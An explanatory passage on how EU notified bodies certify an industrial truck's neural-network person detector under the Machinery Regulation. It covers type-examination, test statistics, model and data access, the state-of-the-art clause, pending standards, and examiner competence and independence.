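Unit verification makes little sense for a fleet of trucks with the same network, because repeating 6,000 demands on every truck would test the same calculation each time. It might suit a crane built for one port. Full quality assurance relies most heavily on the manufacturer, although the notified body's audit team must include someone with experience as an assessor in the technology concerned, and the team must review the technical file.

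Type-examination is the most natural choice for the truck. Whichever route the manufacturer takes, the notified body's number must follow the CE marking. The manufacturer still declares that the truck complies and takes responsibility for that declaration.

### How type-examination works

1. **Application.** The manufacturer chooses one notified body, confirms in writing that it has not applied to another, submits the file and gives access to a specimen.
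2. **Documents.** The notified body examines whether the design is adequate. It can leave aside the measures for series production in points (h) and (l).
3. **Specimen.** The body checks that the truck matches the file, for example in its camera position, scanner and software version. It can request more specimens if its tests require them.
4. **Tests.** Where the manufacturer followed harmonised standards, the body checks that it applied them correctly. Where it did not, the body has to check whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the essential requirements.
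5. **Report.** The body records what it did and what it found.
6. **Decision.** The body issues a certificate for at most five years, possibly with conditions, or refuses and gives detailed reasons. The manufacturer can appeal.

A specimen truck represents the trained network in other trucks better than it represents their welds or brakes, because a digital signature can show that every truck contains exactly the same network, whereas two welds always differ slightly. The cameras still vary in focus and mounting angle, so the notified body should test trucks at both ends of the permitted range. It could then attach conditions to the certificate, such as requiring a working scanner or prohibiting operation below 100 lux.

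Checking that the detection system works with the truck's brakes remains the manufacturer's job.

### Testing without a harmonised standard

No harmonised standard gives a test for a learned person detector, so step 4 requires the notified body to carry out "appropriate examinations and tests" or have others do so. Where there is no standard or common specification, Annex X explicitly leaves the notified body to decide which tests are appropriate. Neither annex sets a number of demands or an acceptable miss rate.

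Two notified bodies could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same truck. Suppose its camera misses 10 demands in 10,000, twice the permitted rate. A body that spends ten hours staging 300 demands has only a 26% chance of seeing a miss. A body that spends two weeks staging 2,400 has a 91% chance. Even if the longer test produces no miss, it shows only that the rate is below 12.5 in 10,000. The examiner still depends on the manufacturer's 6,000 demands, and so should watch some of them and check how the engineers chose the rest.

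Manufacturers can choose their notified body, which gives them an incentive to look for an undemanding one. To limit this, the Regulation requires notified bodies to inform each other of refusals and to use the guidance of their coordination group, and it requires the Commission to investigate doubts about a body's competence. These rules help to expose a body that is careless by common standards, but they don't set a common standard for learned functions.

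Conventional sensor tests may use a standard object, such as a black cylinder, that the sensor has to detect. A fixed catalogue of tests would make decisions more consistent, but Locherer and colleagues point out that a neural network can memorize the objects in a known catalogue and pass without being able to detect people reliably. They suggest that the certification body create its own representative data and keep them secret.

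For the truck, the body would have to record these data with the manufacturer's camera, at the right height and with the right lens, so it could not use one collection for every applicant. The duty to give detailed reasons for a refusal also makes it harder to keep the data secret. If the body hands over the recordings in which the network missed people, engineers can train the network on them and pass the next time. It would be better for the body to describe the weakness, such as poor detection of crouching people in dim light, and retest with new recordings.

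Since July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI has let member states allow tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions before certification, provided they first adopt a national framework and notify the Commission. A notified body could follow such a test to gather further evidence of how often people actually step in front of the truck.

### Access to code, data and the trained model

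National authorities can request the source code or programming logic of safety software. The European Union defines source code as "unambiguous and understandable to humans", so the numbers in the truck's network are not source code. "Programming logic" has no definition. Nobody programmed the numbers, but a lawyer could argue that they are the logic of a learned function.

Article 10(10) gives authorities a better basis because it requires the manufacturer to provide all the information and documentation necessary to demonstrate conformity. If an authority cannot judge the detector without running it, that duty arguably covers the trained model and the test recordings.

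It is less clear whether notified bodies can obtain source code. The application for type-examination has to include the documentation in Annex IV, but point (m) mentions source code only in connection with requests from national authorities. The AI Act is more explicit. Under point 4.5 of its procedure, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 7*, a notified body can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters if it gives reasons and has first exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking. The version on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website adds that access remains subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

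| | Notified body under the Machinery Regulation | Notified body under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | A description in the file | Full access where its task requires it |
| Trained model and parameters | Not mentioned | Access as a last resort, on a reasoned request |
| Its own tests | Required where the manufacturer did not use harmonised standards | Required if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory |

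The AI Act's access rules may never apply to machinery, but machinery law is at least as strict about testing. While there is no harmonised standard, the notified body has to test the detector, or have it tested, even if the manufacturer's own results look satisfactory.

Reading the model's parameters can reasonably be a last resort, because they would reveal little about the truck's safety, but running the model is one of the quickest checks available. If each demand consists of 12 pictures and the truck's computer processes ten a second, the examiner can replay 6,000 recorded demands in two hours, while staging them again would take 200 hours. The manufacturer could supply a sealed computer that accepts pictures and returns scores, so that the examiner never sees the parameters. Some methods, such as formal verification, do need the parameters, and for those the manufacturer can rely on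 the professional secrecy that the body's staff are bound by.

The recordings also pose a privacy problem because they show identifiable workers. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says that access to manufacturers' data must comply with the EU's data protection law. When a truck manufacturer makes the recordings, it should obtain consent that covers outside examiners, since asking hundreds of volunteers again later would be difficult.

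### When the state of the art falls short

A manufacturer that cannot prove the truck's miss rate might turn to point 3 of the general principles in Annex III. Under that point, the essential requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes it impossible to meet their objectives, the manufacturer must design the machine to approach those objectives as far as possible.

Industry associations raised this clause with the European Commission's expert group in April 2025, in a query about mobile machines that can touch overhead power lines. Some of these machines had no ready technical solution. The industry group Orgalim argued that a solution should count only if it is available on the market. Germany objected to endorsing any particular state of the art because technology will progress, and the Commission agreed. Each manufacturer therefore has to justify its own use of the clause.

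The clause gives the truck's manufacturer some help with section 3.3.3, which requires devices that detect any human nearby who could be at risk. No device detects every person every time, so a literal reading would exclude laser scanners as well as cameras. The clause supports a more realistic reading, under which a very low miss rate is acceptable if nobody can reasonably achieve a lower one.

The state of the art includes every available way of meeting the objective, not only the technology the manufacturer prefers. A manufacturer therefore cannot use it to defend a camera network when a conventional scanner would have protected people better. If a slower truck with two scanners would miss fewer people, the manufacturer has to explain why it did not build that truck.

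The clause also may not excuse missing evidence, because it concerns objectives that a design cannot meet. The manufacturer's design may meet the objectives without anyone being able to show it. In either case, the manufacturer must still estimate the risk and document the result. A manufacturer who relies on the clause should state in the file which objective the truck falls short of, by how much, which alternatives the manufacturer considered and what protects people from the remaining risk.

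The state of the art can also change after certification. The notified body has to follow such changes and decide whether they call for further investigation, and the manufacturer has to ensure that the truck still complies. If much better person detectors become normal within two years, the manufacturer can't wait for the five-year certificate to expire.

### Standards in preparation

The Commission adopted a formal request for new machinery standards, M/605, on 20 January 2025. The request covers safety features that use AI, and the resulting standards are supposed to build on those for the AI Act. The most urgent standards were due by 20 January 2026, and the request remains valid until 2034.

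In April 2025, the representative of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He suggested this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. Committees have little experience to put into a standard while such products are rare, and the products are harder to certify without a standard. The AI Act's standards are also late, which delays anything that builds on them.

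By April 2026, the European Commission and the standards organisations were completing a review of about 670 existing machinery standards to decide which could give a presumption of conformity under the new Regulation. The Commission expects to cite some with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. A truck manufacturer could therefore follow a cited standard for the brakes and the emergency stop and still have no presumption of conformity for the camera network.

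Work on protecting software against corruption is further ahead. The public inquiry on the draft standard, EN 50742, ended in February 2026, and the standards organisations were aiming to publish the standard in October. It should help the manufacturer show that nobody has altered the model, but not that the model detects people.

A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it. After a court judgment in March 2024, copyright problems delayed the citation of standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC, which are also writing the main documents on AI and functional safety. Citations had resumed by March 2026, when the Commission added 21 standards to the list for the old directive.

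The Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something unsuitable, and if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Complying with these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as complying with a cited standard. They would solve the legal problem faster than the technical one, because the Commission would also have to decide how many demands are enough and which miss rate is acceptable.

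### Who can examine a learned function

The Danish Technological Institute says it is one of the few organisations in Europe approved to type-examine learned safety functions. The Danish authorities have designated its certification body, Dancert, under the new Regulation. The institute has a commercial reason to stress how rare this is, but Locherer and colleagues also cite a warning about a possible shortage of notified bodies for AI in safety functions. The Commission publishes a list of designated bodies and their tasks. A manufacturer should check that the list shows a designation for points 5 and 6 specifically, because a body may be designated only for other products, such as vehicle lifts.

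A designated body may have no experience with neural networks. Article 30 requires technical knowledge and sufficient experience for each kind of machinery, but does not mention machine learning. Under the AI Act, bodies that apply for designation must state which types of AI they can assess, and the European Union's list has a separate code for machine learning that processes images and video. Machinery no longer appears on that list, so a body could examine the truck's detector without having declared competence in image recognition. The manufacturer can ask who will check the statistics, whether that person has evaluated a trained network before, and how the body will choose its own test cases.

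In April 2025, Ireland asked whether manufacturers would need separate notified bodies for machinery and AI. The Commission had no definitive answer, and the notified bodies had set up a working group on AI safety features. Since the change of July 2026, the AI Act's own assessment procedure no longer applies to machinery, which largely settles the question there. The notified bodies for machinery now have to supply the AI expertise themselves.

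Keeping examiners independent is also difficult while experts are scarce. Notified bodies may not design the products they assess or offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence, and their managers' pay may not depend on the number or results of assessments. The Danish institute offers development advice, training and type-examination, and presents itself as a technical sparring partner during development. Offering both advice and examination can be lawful if the institute keeps them apart, but it does not explain in its description how it would do so when one client uses both. Locherer and colleagues suggest that notified bodies could closely supervise projects during development, which raises a similar problem. An examiner who attends every design meeting will understand the detector much better, but may find it awkward to reject a decision that nobody questioned at the time.

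Outsiders have little chance of finding out which learned safety functions have passed an examination, or on what evidence. The Regulation does not require anyone to publish certificates. Authorities and other notified bodies can obtain copies, but the notified body that did the examination needs the manufacturer's agreement to release its evaluation report, except to meet its obligations to the authority that oversees it. A warehouse operator who wants to know why the truck's detector was certified can find the certificate's reference in the declaration of conformity, but has to ask the manufacturer for the report.
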